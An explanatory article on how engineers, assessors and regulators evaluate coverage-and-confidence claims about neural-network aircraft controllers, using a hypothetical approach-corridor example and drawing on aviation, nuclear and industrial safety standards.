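# How safety engineers and certifiers judge probabilistic reachability claims

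## What a probabilistic reachability claim is and who has to accept it

A probabilistic reachability claim is a statement that a system with a learned controller will stay within a stated set of states on all but a small share of its runs, together with a level of confidence in that statement. A developer might claim with 99.9% confidence that an aircraft will leave its approach corridor on at most one approach in a thousand. Engineers make such claims about aircraft, cars and robots controlled by neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data instead of the written rules that older control software follows. The methods come from control theory and statistics, but the people who decide whether a claim is good enough to let passengers board the aircraft often had no part in the mathematics.

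### The aircraft in the corridor

In a hypothetical example, a neural network flies a small aircraft on its final approach. A camera in the nose photographs the runway ten times a second, and the network turns each picture into commands for the control surfaces and the throttle. At 90 knots the last three nautical miles take two minutes, so the network issues about 1,200 commands before reaching the runway. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor around the ideal path, which is wide at the far end and narrow near the ground. Leaving the corridor at any point counts as failure, even if the aircraft comes back. Researchers have worked on real versions of this problem. For example, *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) set out to verify a network that guides an aircraft to the runway from camera images.

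The controller and the aircraft form a closed loop, in which every command changes the next picture the network receives. The claim therefore has to concern whole runs, and a score on a test set of runway photographs is poor evidence about the approach. A network could misjudge every picture by a few feet and still fly well, because the next picture gives it a chance to correct. Another network could get nearly every test picture right and still drift off course, because one bad command takes the aircraft to a spot from which the runway looks unlike anything in the training data.

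Engineers describe the aircraft at any moment by its state, a list of numbers for position, speed, attitude and rates of turn (the usual model has twelve). The reachable set is all the states the system can get to from given starting states within a given time. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write the set at time t as

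R_t = { Φ(t; t₀, x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, d ∈ D }

Here x₀ is a starting state, d is a disturbance such as a particular history of gusts, and Φ is the rule that gives the aircraft's state at time t from its start at time t₀. Together, these sets form a tube through the air over the two minutes. The unsafe set is every state in which the aircraft is outside the corridor. If the tube and the unsafe set have no state in common, no approach can leave the corridor.

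In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call a state "safe" only if some sequence of commands can still keep the system within its limits. An aircraft that is a metre from the edge of its corridor and banking hard outward is still inside the corridor, but it is not safe because no command can stop it from leaving.

### Two kinds of evidence

For a system like this nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. A developer can enclose it from outside, or sample it.

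A worst-case proof, also called a sound bound, encloses every state the system can reach. The software starts with a box, or another convenient shape, that contains every starting state. It then calculates a second box certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats. If no box touches the unsafe set, the aircraft stays in the corridor under every behaviour the model allows. Because the boxes are deliberately too big, an overlap with the unsafe set may mean that the aircraft can enter it, or only that the box was too large. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore labels such a result inconclusive rather than unsafe.

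A coverage statement comes from sampled runs. The engineer specifies a probability distribution over starting positions, winds and light, samples conditions from it, and flies or simulates a run under each. The engineer then concludes that at most a fraction ε of future runs from the same distribution will leave the stated set, so coverage is 1 − ε. Because an unlucky sample could support a false statement, the engineer also reports a confidence of 1 − β, where β is an upper bound on the probability of such a sample.

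People settle for sampling, even though a proof seems better, mainly because a proof can overestimate where the system might go. A simple proof tool works out the range of commands the network might give anywhere in a box of positions, then the range of motions that could follow, without tracking which command belongs to which position. It therefore has to rule out an aircraft left of the centreline steering further left, even if the network always steers right from there. The next step then starts from the enlarged box. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied an aircraft taxiing under a camera-fed network. An earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the one they got by keeping positions and commands linked and treating several steps at once. Proofs can also require too much computation. Lin and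 Bansal (2024), in *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction*, note that the classical method, which solves a differential equation over the whole state space, needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The tools keep improving, but they are still far from handling the corridor problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition for closed-loop proof tools. The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs, whereas a camera delivers many thousands of pixels. The longest benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, runs for about 500 control steps. One of the four tools verified it, but only from a reduced set of starting states. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable but the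 computed reachable set blew up. Akinwande and colleagues tested a newer tool on a version of the same suite. It certified six of the eight instances whose specifications hold, and docking was one of the two it could not settle.

The camera adds a difficulty that faster software will not remove, because no one knows how to describe mathematically all the images a real runway could produce. Cai and colleagues replace the real world with a trained image generator and prove results that cover every image it can make. They acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

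Sampling avoids much of this. A simulator can run a network of any size, and counting exits from the corridor is no harder with twelve state variables than with two. But the resulting claim always allows for failures, at an exception rate ε, and doesn't specify when they occur. They might be scattered at random, or a mistake in the training data might cause a failure on every approach flown into a low sun.

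*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows that an estimate of the reachable set can meet its coverage guarantee and still miss a thin region far from the rest, provided that runs seldom end there. It also shows how many independent samples are needed for every part of the set to lie within a distance r of the estimate. In the worst case the number grows like (e^(LT)/r)^n, where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run and L is a limit on how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. With twelve state variables, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 2¹², or 4,096. Sampling therefore avoids exponential growth in computation only if a share of runs can be left unaccounted for, and recovering the whole set takes much the same computation as formal proof.

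Developers produce coverage statements in three main ways:

- Scenario optimisation fits the smallest set of a chosen shape around the sampled runs, sometimes after discarding a few, and bounds the share of future runs that will fall outside it.
- Conformal prediction starts from a set somebody has already proposed, scores fresh runs by how far they stray from it, and moves the boundary to a chosen quantile of those scores.
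- Plain failure counting, which statisticians call the holdout method, fixes the set first, flies fresh runs and counts the exits.

All three methods, in the form Dietrich and colleagues compare, assume that the runs are independent draws from one distribution. A reviewer has reason to ask which method the developer used, because they are easy to confuse. Conformal prediction requires the analyst to choose the error rate before looking at the data. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Lin and Bansal instead based it on the number of violations they had observed, so the guarantee does not hold. Correcting this error makes the result somewhat less accurate. When the aim is only to check an existing set, Dietrich and colleagues generally favour counting, which gives tight bounds with few assumptions.

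Proof and sampling can also be combined. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the perception network's error statistically, then uses a reachability proof to carry that bound through the known equations of motion. For the corridor, this would mean sampling the camera's errors to bound them, then proving which states are reachable within that bound. The result is still a coverage statement, since the proof holds only on runs where the error stays within its bound. If the bound is loose, the excess also compounds from step to step, as it does with the boxes.

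### From hazard to certificate

Inside the developer's company, a safety engineer is responsible for the claim. Well before any sampling, the engineer starts with the hazard, a condition that can hurt people (called a failure condition in aviation). Here the hazard is "the aircraft leaves the approach corridor". The engineer assigns each hazard a severity class according to the worst credible outcome. In civil aviation the classes that matter are, in increasing severity, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a mild case, a network that spots No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. Loss of the warning counts as minor because the pilot is still looking out of the window, and the tolerable rate is one in a thousand flight hours.

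The same reasoning applies in the corridor, where the severity of an exit depends on the conditions of the flight rather than on the network. With an attentive pilot in clear air, an exit may lead to nothing worse than a second attempt at landing. In cloud, near a hill, with nobody at the controls, it could kill everyone aboard. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure in a billion hours for flight control of that criticality. The limits for these two uses differ by a factor of a million, although the network and its reported ε are the same.

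Severity also sets the assurance level, which is the degree of development rigour the standard demands. Aircraft hardware gets both a rate and a level, but software gets only a level because the guidelines deliberately attach no failure probability to it. Pai expects regulators to ask for both when the component is a trained model. How that would fit existing practice is far from settled. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the repeated retraining and revision of machine learning and the document-heavy, stage-by-stage process in DO-178C and ARP4754A, the aviation standards for software and for whole systems. It also cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality.

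For this reason, the engineer usually places a coverage statement in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The case for the corridor might open with a claim about daylight approaches to listed runways in winds below some limit. The coverage statement would support one branch of the argument. Other branches would have to show that the simulator flies like the aircraft, that the network on board is the one the team tested, and that the system responds sensibly when the camera ices over. British rail and nuclear projects explicitly use safety cases. Aircraft certification relies more on showing compliance with listed requirements, but the underlying argument can take the same form.

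The engineer who writes the safety case cannot be the one to accept it. An independent assessor, from another department or an outside firm depending on the standard, looks for missing hazards, repeats some of the analysis and asks where the runs came from. The assessor gives an opinion, but permission comes from the certifying authority. For aircraft, this is a body such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its officials decide whether the applicant has shown compliance with the rules in force, rather than judging the aircraft's general merits. If those rules did not foresee the design, the officials can write special conditions for it.

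The regulator makes the rules and may also certify products against them, as the FAA does. In Europe, the Commission adopts the binding regulations, while EASA drafts them and issues certificates. Some industries have no outside certifier. American carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without approval in advance.

ε is both a measurement, which is the engineer's to make, and a judgement about how many failures the public should accept, which is not. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the test results is making the regulator's decision. Levy and Perl propose to separate the two formally. A public authority would first fix the acceptable failure probability and the operating conditions, and a statistical test would then show whether the system meets them. They complain that the main AI rulebooks, including the EU's AI Act, never state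 acceptable risk as a number. Setting the requirements first carries over easily to the corridor, but their test does not, because it estimates how often small random changes to an input make a network misclassify it, which describes the network outside its loop.

An official with the corridor claim on the desk has roughly these questions to get through, in this order:

1. What do the two numbers, coverage and confidence, commit the developer to?
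2. Does the governing standard let a probability count as evidence about a neural network at all?
3. What failure rate does the severity demand, and how many runs would it take to show it?
4. Do the sampled runs resemble the approaches the aircraft will fly, and does the simulator resemble the aircraft?
5. Has anyone accepted a comparable claim before, for automatic landing or collision avoidance, for other neural networks in aircraft, for cars, or for industrial robots?
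6. Is the remaining risk tolerable?
7. If it is not, or if nobody can tell, should the developer have to produce a worst-case proof instead?

People who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also disagree on the last question. They dispute whether any safety guarantee could be more than a probability.

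## Reading the two numbers, coverage and confidence

An official can check the arithmetic of a corridor claim on a pocket calculator. Let p be the true share of approaches that leave the corridor. One approach stays inside with probability 1 − p, so N independent approaches all stay inside with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than ε, that probability is less than (1 − ε)^N. The developer therefore chooses N so that

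(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

and flies N approaches. If none of them leaves the corridor, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − β, because a controller worse than ε would produce so clean a record with a probability below β.

Take ε = 0.001 and β = 0.000001. Solving for N gives ln β / ln(1 − ε) = 13,808.6, so the developer needs 13,809 approaches, or about 460 hours of simulated flying. Other choices give these totals:

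| Confidence | Runs for 99.9% coverage | Runs for 99.99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 99.9% | 6,905 | 69,075 |
| 99.9999% | 13,809 | 138,149 |

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra runs than raising coverage. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% confidence cuts the chance of a misleading sample a thousandfold and only doubles the number of runs, whereas demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. For the failure rates that aviation demands of critical functions, the number of runs becomes impractical. A developer who wants to report an impressive string of nines will therefore find it much easier to do so by raising the confidence.

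If some approaches do leave the corridor, the claim survives in a weaker form. Lin and Bansal use the general rule, which adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. A single exit in 13,809 approaches raises ε from 1 in a thousand to about 1.2 in a thousand at the same confidence. The developer has to set N before starting, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep flying until the record looks good enough.

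A bigger test doesn't always mean a stronger claim, either. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky et al., 2024) presents a toolbox that checks neural networks by sampling. For 99.9% probability and 99.9% confidence, one of its two methods needs 12,510 samples and the other needs 3,800,452. Checking a set fixed in advance takes 6,905, as in the table. The second method needs 3.8 million because it estimates the distribution of the outputs' distances from the edge of the set, accurate to 0.001 at every distance.

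### 99.9999% confidence is not 99.9999% safety

If a fleet flies 100,000 approaches a year, a controller that exactly meets the claim, with ε = 0.001, will leave the corridor about 100 times a year. The 99.9999% confidence does not reduce that number. A reader who mistakes the confidence for the probability of staying in the corridor would expect one exit every ten years, a thousand times too few.

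The controller may be much safer than claimed, since ε is only an upper limit, but a test with no exits can't show how much safer. A controller that fails once in 10,000 approaches, or about ten times a year in this fleet, still has a one-in-four chance of completing all 13,809 runs without an exit.

Specialists also mix up coverage and confidence. In one figure caption, Lin and Bansal set the confidence at 0.9, calculate that at least 99.979% of the starting states in their set are safe, and then call the 99.979% "confidence" too. They also describe a drop in safety from 99.999% to 99.974% as small, in exchange for enlarging the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81 of the volume. That may be a good trade, but it multiplies the permitted failures by 26, which is easier to see after subtracting each figure from 100%, giving 0.001% and 0.026%.

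Elsewhere Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which they say is so small that 1 − β has no practical importance. This is sensible because it leaves the reader only one number to consider. For the corridor, it would take 36,823 runs. But β accounts only for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. The chance of a mistake in the simulator's wind model is far greater than one in a million, and no choice of β allows for it.

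### What β is the probability of

β, here one in a million, is the probability that a controller worse than ε would pass the test. The official wants to know the probability that this controller, having passed, is worse than ε, which β does not measure.

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, addressed this confusion in a joint project that ended in May 2021. In the project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that people commonly misinterpret a confidence level as the probability that the true value lies in the reported interval. On the standard interpretation of statistics, the true value is a fixed number, so it is either in the interval or not. The confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is, so if many teams repeated the whole test, at least that percentage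 of their intervals would contain the true value.

To get the probability the official wants, someone has to supply a prior, a judgement made before the test about how good such controllers tend to be. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the test result. For example, if one in ten controllers submitted for approval is good and fails once in 100,000 approaches, while the other nine fail slightly more than once in a thousand, then a controller that completes 13,809 runs without failure has about a 1 in 97,000 chance of being bad. This is ten times β, but still tiny. If the developer had asked for only 95% confidence, which takes 2,995 runs, bad controllers would pass 5% of the time. Because there are nine times as many bad controllers as good ones, nearly a third of those that passed would be bad.

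The two readings agree almost exactly under a different prior, one that treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability after N clean runs that the rate exceeds ε is then (1 − ε)^(N+1), practically the same as β. This may be why the mistake so often has no consequences. But this prior is odd for an aircraft controller, since it makes a failure rate above one half as likely as one below it. A very small β makes the choice of prior matter much less, which is another reason to do the extra runs it requires.

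The two numbers are easy to misread because papers name them differently. Dietrich and colleagues call ε the "accuracy" and β the "confidence", so their confidence is 10⁻⁹ where an engineer would expect 99.9999999%. Cima and colleagues use β for the confidence level itself, such as 95%. Pai, writing for aircraft certifiers in 2025, dropped the usual words to avoid misinterpretation, because in certification accuracy is something a specification demands of equipment and confidence is what rigorous development is supposed to provide. Pai instead calls ε the "tolerance" and replaces β with δ, the "probabilistic upper bound". Readers still have to check the definition, because Pai's ε limits the gap between the measured and true error rates, not the failure rate itself.

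### Conformal claims with only one number

Some claims have a coverage but no confidence. These usually come from split conformal prediction, where the fresh runs are called calibration runs.

Suppose the developer flies 99 calibration approaches and scores each by its largest deviation from the ideal path. For a 10% miss rate, the developer sorts the scores and sets the boundary at the 90th smallest. If these approaches and a new one are independent draws from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which would put it within the boundary. The method is popular because the developer can use this argument without knowing anything about the aircraft or the network.

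The 90% is called marginal coverage, and it is an average over both the new approach and the 99 calibration runs. But a developer calibrates only once, and the aircraft then flies with the resulting boundary. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration achieves. For 99 runs and a 10% miss rate, it is Beta(90, 10), a bell-like curve with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. So 46% of developers who follow the procedure correctly get a boundary with less than 90% coverage, and about one in 17 gets less than 85%. These figures assume no ties between scores, and ties can only raise the coverage. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises the same problem for doctors, who may be working with an "unlucky" calibration set without knowing it.

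More calibration runs narrow the spread. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 runs typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. The Beta distribution also lets a developer state both numbers, so 99 runs support a claim of 84.6% coverage with 95% confidence. Combining high confidence with a narrow spread requires many runs. With β at 10⁻⁹ and a target of 95% coverage, Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 calibration runs to land within five percentage points and 72,347 to land within half a point.

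Conformal prediction can also mislead when the only question is whether a run failed. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that three published papers on the safety of control systems, including Lin and Bansal's, misinterpret the method's guarantee. Their counterexample uses two calibration runs. If both fail, the method predicts "safe or unsafe" for the next run, which can't be wrong. Otherwise, it predicts "safe". Suppose that 30% of runs fail and the developer wants to claim at most 20%. The theorem guarantees that the prediction will reach 80% coverage at least 4% of the time. It does so 9% of the time, but only when both calibration runs fail and the prediction is "safe or unsafe". In the other 91% of cases, the method predicts "safe" for a system that fails too often, so the guarantee holds without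 giving any information about the failure rate.

Coppola and Mazo recommend the older statistical method of counting failures. For a set fixed in advance, this gives the same inequality Lin and Bansal used, so the formula is sound even though the conformal argument for it is not. On 1,500 test runs, Dietrich and colleagues got an average failure bound of 2.26% by counting and 2.80% with their corrected conformal method.

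### An average over starting states

A coverage statement averages over all the conditions in the sample. If the aircraft met a low sun over a wet runway once in 20,000 approaches, and the network always steered out of the corridor when it did, the overall failure rate would be 1 in 20,000. That is far below the claimed limit, so the claim would be true, and there is an even chance that none of the 13,809 test runs would include those conditions. The fleet would still have about five exits a year, and the low average would not reduce the risk to a pilot who met that sun and that runway.

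Asking for the same coverage at every starting state cannot fix this. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) recalls a proof that, when conditions vary continuously, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution can guarantee such coverage only by predicting an infinitely large set. The reason is that no two approaches start in exactly the same state, so the data contain at most one run from any given state, and any conclusion about that state must assume that nearby states behave similarly. A network that reacts badly to one pattern of glare may violate that assumption.

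A developer can make separate claims for groups of conditions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes versions of the method that aim for coverage within groups, and notes that ordinary coverage can be too high in some regions and too low in others. Cima and colleagues likewise want developers to check average errors over subsets of the operating space, so that a good overall mean doesn't hide a weak region. Separate claims require more runs, and someone has to identify the relevant conditions first. If the official wants the 0.001 claim for low sun separately, the developer has to fly 13,809 approaches into low sun.

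### Per picture, per approach, per hour

A failure rate means little without its unit. In the corridor claim, the 0.001 applies to a whole approach, which has about 1,200 commands. If it applied to each command instead, and errors were independent, 70% of approaches would contain at least one error. To guarantee 0.001 per approach without assuming independence, the developer would need an error rate of about 8 in ten million per command. An approach lasts two minutes, so one exit in a thousand approaches is 0.03 exits per hour of approach flying, or 0.001 per flight hour if each flight lasts an hour and includes one approach.

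The conversion can also work in the developer's favour. In Pai's No Entry sign example, the safety analysis allows two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network may still miss the sign in one picture out of ten, because the system looks at twelve pictures and needs only six detections. Seven or more misses out of twelve are very rare if the misses are independent.

The benefit of the vote depends largely on that "if", because a smear on the lens could spoil all twelve pictures together, and the vote would then help very little. Cima and colleagues point out that a large error on one frame is more likely to be followed by another on the next when the network is operating in conditions for which it had little training data. For the corridor, it is safer to count whole approaches, since each one already includes the effects of any dependence between its errors.

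### Leaving the set is not the same as an accident

The predicted set may lie well inside the corridor. If the aircraft leaves the set, the prediction was wrong, but the aircraft may still have plenty of room. To turn ε into an accident rate, the safety engineer has to multiply it by the chance that an aircraft that leaves the set also leaves the corridor, and by the chance that leaving the corridor hurts someone. The engineer needs separate evidence for each of these probabilities.

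The opposite error is worse because if the set overlaps the unsafe region, an aircraft can stay inside the set and still crash. Even 99.9% coverage of such a set does not show that the aircraft is safe.

The exit rate also depends on where the developer put the boundary. Dietrich and colleagues started with a set that was already very accurate and applied conformal prediction with a 95% coverage target. To meet the target, the procedure cut the set's volume by 3.2 units, whereas scenario optimisation cut it by only 0.2. The simulated system's behaviour had not changed, but many more of its runs now counted as misses.

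### Picking the winner

The zero-failure rule assumes one controller, chosen before the test, but developers often have twenty. If all twenty are slightly worse than the limit, and the developer tests each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes without a failure is 64%, provided their failures are unrelated. The developer then submits that controller with a report that is accurate but leaves out the other nineteen.

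If the developer discloses all twenty candidates, dividing β by the number of candidates corrects for the chance that one passes by luck, even if they all fly the same runs. For the corridor, this raises the number of runs required from 13,809 to 16,803. No correction of this kind works if the engineers study the failures, retrain the network and fly the same approaches again, because the network may have learned those particular approaches. Cima and colleagues keep the test data out of training and model selection, and warn that evaluating several models on it needs careful control. An assessor should therefore ask how many controllers the developer tried on these runs, including any the developer has not mentioned.

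### Two-number claims that regulators already accept

Officials in other fields have used such pairs for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan 4.4 Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), written for its staff, includes a "95/95" criterion, which requires at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod avoids a boiling transition during normal operation and expected disturbances. In a boiling transition, a film of steam covers the rod and slows the escape of heat, so the metal can overheat. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes a similar rule for accidents in which the reactor loses coolant. The analyst must show, at a stated confidence, that the fuel's metal cladding has at least a 95% probability of staying within a 1,200 °C limit.

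One common way to meet a 95/95 requirement is the zero-failure rule, which nuclear engineers call Wilks' formula. The analyst runs the accident simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and compares the worst result with the limit. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the formula can work with as few as 59 runs but tends to substantially overestimate the true 95th percentile, which errs on the safe side.

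The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a 95% probability of staying within the temperature limit in Regulatory Guide 1.157, its guidance on realistic calculations of coolant loss. It chose 95% mainly for consistency with standard engineering practice, since its staff had accepted that level for similar quantities before. I think the conditions attached to the number matter more than the number itself. The calculation assumes that the accident has already happened and must use the worst break in the piping. The analyst must also check the computer code against experiments at several scales. The remaining 5% is the probability of exceeding the temperature limit, not of releasing radiation.

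Aircraft structures have an even closer counterpart. For a part whose failure would bring down the structure, American rules for large aircraft require a design strength that 99% of the material will exceed, with 95% confidence. Engineers call this an A-basis value. Without any assumption about how strength is distributed, finding it takes 299 specimens, and the weakest one sets the value. If other parts could take over the load, 90% is enough. Here too, other safeguards support the number. The specimens come from the material that manufacturers use, and the structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, so a piece from the weakest 1% does not normally break.

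These precedents show that a regulator can accept a probability stated with a confidence level. They don't justify accepting 95% or 99% for the corridor, where every approach is a routine event and the claim is about actual exits, with no further margin built in.

### Stating the claim correctly

A developer with a clean record could write:

> Before the test, we fixed the controller, the corridor and the number of runs. We tested no other controller on these runs. We drew 13,809 complete approaches independently from the stated distribution of starting positions, winds and light, and flew them in the stated simulator. None left the corridor. If more than one in a thousand such approaches would leave it, the chance of seeing none leave in a test like this would be less than one in a million. The limit of one in a thousand is an average over the stated distribution. It does not apply separately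 to each starting condition, and it is not an accident rate.

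## Whether the governing standard lets a probability count

A certifier can reject a correctly worded probabilistic claim because the governing standard doesn't allow it. Most safety standards allow probabilities for one kind of failure but not for another, and engineers disagree about which kind a neural network's mistakes are.

### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

A random failure is one whose timing engineers treat as chance, such as a pump bearing wearing out. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps, count the breakdowns and expect about as many in the next thousand. Duplicating the pump also reduces the risk. If each of two pumps independently fails on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million.

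A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer mistypes a formula, every copy of the program gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so a second computer running that program adds no protection against this error. Correcting the formula removes the failure permanently.

Standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures. They address systematic failures by requiring rigorous development practices, such as written requirements, code that engineers can trace back to those requirements, thorough tests and independent review.

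For large aircraft, the numbers are in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule known as 25.1309:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
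| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"About" here means that a calculated rate may exceed the limit by a factor of two for major conditions and three for the two more severe classes. Applicants need not calculate a rate for minor conditions. Small aircraft like the one in the corridor have separate guidance, with looser limits for the smallest.

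On hour-long flights, the corridor claim amounts to a 10⁻³ probability per flight hour of leaving the corridor. That is acceptable if leaving the corridor is classed as minor, but it is a hundred times too high if classed as major and a million times too high if classed as catastrophic.

Even for hardware, the FAA treats meeting the numerical limits as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, so a design in which losing one camera could cause a crash is unacceptable even if cameras almost never break. As with software, the agency declines to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics, whose likelihood it does not consider feasible to estimate.

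### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

The FAA explains that engineers used to find design errors by testing a system exhaustively. They can't do this for a complex system, because there are too many states to test or nobody can list them all. The applicant may instead rely on a rigorous process, which the FAA calls "development assurance". For software, the agency recognises DO-178C as a way to do this.

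In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Holloway (2015) of NASA quotes the relevant passages from two editions of the standard. The committee that wrote the 1992 edition, DO-178B, had hoped to set numerical requirements for the probability of software errors, but after examining the available methods it concluded that nobody could trust their results "at the level required for this purpose". Applicants could still propose a reliability model if they justified it in the certification plan and the authority agreed. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, omits both the hope of setting numerical requirements and the permission to propose a model. Holloway suggests that one could reasonably read this as a fall in acceptance of these methods.

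The 2011 wording of DO-178C withholds guidance only on methods that predict reliability from facts about development, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. This is a narrower exclusion than people often assume. Flying 13,809 approaches and counting exits is not such a method, so the wording does not forbid the developer's claim, but DO-178C provides no way for it to earn credit. The FAA's guidance on 25.1309 is voluntary and the agency will consider other ways of showing compliance, so the developer can try to persuade it.

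DO-178B sets objectives for each software level instead of a failure rate, and it is unclear how the two are related. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby lists the number of objectives at each level beside the corresponding failure rate: 28 for 10⁻³, 57 for 10⁻⁵, 65 for 10⁻⁷ and 66 for 10⁻⁹. The last step cuts the tolerable rate a hundredfold and adds one objective, although the higher levels also require more independent checking. Rushby calls the missing connection between objectives and probabilities a conundrum.

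Littlewood and Strigini (2014) describe an indirect connection between development checks and the probability of failure. Reviews and traceability checks give engineers confidence that faults are rare, and the engineers infer from this, without measuring failures, that failures are improbable. This inference works reasonably well for a program that might contain no relevant faults, but badly for the corridor network, which judges almost every picture slightly wrong. Its developer can argue only that these errors seldom add up to an exit.

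Leaving software out of the safety calculation has the same effect as giving it a failure rate of zero. Jones (2024) objected on the same mailing list that software could then never count as the cause of a failure, which makes the zero a self-fulfilling prophecy. The zero is best understood as an accounting convention for ordinary software, because engineers deal with design errors elsewhere in the safety case, but it is false for a network with a known error rate on its test pictures.

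### The same line in factories and cars

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level has a band of permitted failure rates. Engineers calculate whether the hardware falls within the band. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) points out that the standard does not require anyone to quantify a probability for software. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, also includes no explicit probability estimate for software. It assumes that enough rigour reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

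IEC 61508 provides for statistics about software only in an informative annex, which describes how to estimate failure probabilities from earlier use of exactly the same program, a form of proven-in-use argument. This would not help the corridor developer with a new network, which has no record of use. Retraining a network changes it, so the record would then have to start again.

Kaindl and Kramer would give probability a larger role for learned components than these standards give it for ordinary code. They propose measuring a network's error rate in controlled experiments, adding a margin for unseen data and using the total in the hazard analysis. If the total is too high, the developer trains on more data and tries again. They admit that adding hand-picked difficult cases can break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They also report that the theoretical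 margins available in 2020 still differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude.

### Does a deterministic network have a failure rate?

Developers normally freeze a network's weights before certification, so from then on the same picture always produces the same command. Some engineers conclude that no failure rate can apply, because every wrong command is a design fault triggered by a particular input. They want the developer to find and remove the fault, and they fear that a rate would make a repeatable mistake look random.

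The opposing view comes from research on software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that probabilistic claims about failure concern repeated executions. A program may be perfectly predictable on each input, but if inputs arrive at random, failures do too. Pai accepts that a frozen network is deterministic and its errors systematic, and still defines its probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x

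Here Pr(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network responds wrongly to it and 0 if it responds correctly. Training determines 1(x), but Pr(x) depends on where and when people use the network.

Pai's inputs are single pictures, but for the corridor's closed loop, x has to be everything that determines a whole approach, including the starting state and the history of wind and light. The indicator 1(x) then shows whether the resulting path leaves the corridor.

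A failure probability is still meaningful when the failure is deterministic. The network in the earlier example always steers out when there is a low sun over a wet runway, which happens once in 20,000 approaches. If it makes no other serious mistakes, its failures are entirely systematic, but the sum is still 1 in 20,000 and the fleet still has about five exits a year.

The sceptics are right, though, that the number does not behave like a pump's failure rate. If the fleet moved to a west-facing runway with a busy evening timetable, low sun and wet tarmac might coincide once in 200 approaches, and the same network would then take aircraft out of the corridor 500 times a year. Adding a second copy of the network as a backup would not help either. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 20,000 flights would fail together once in 400 million, but two copies of the network using the same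 camera would still fail together once in 20,000.

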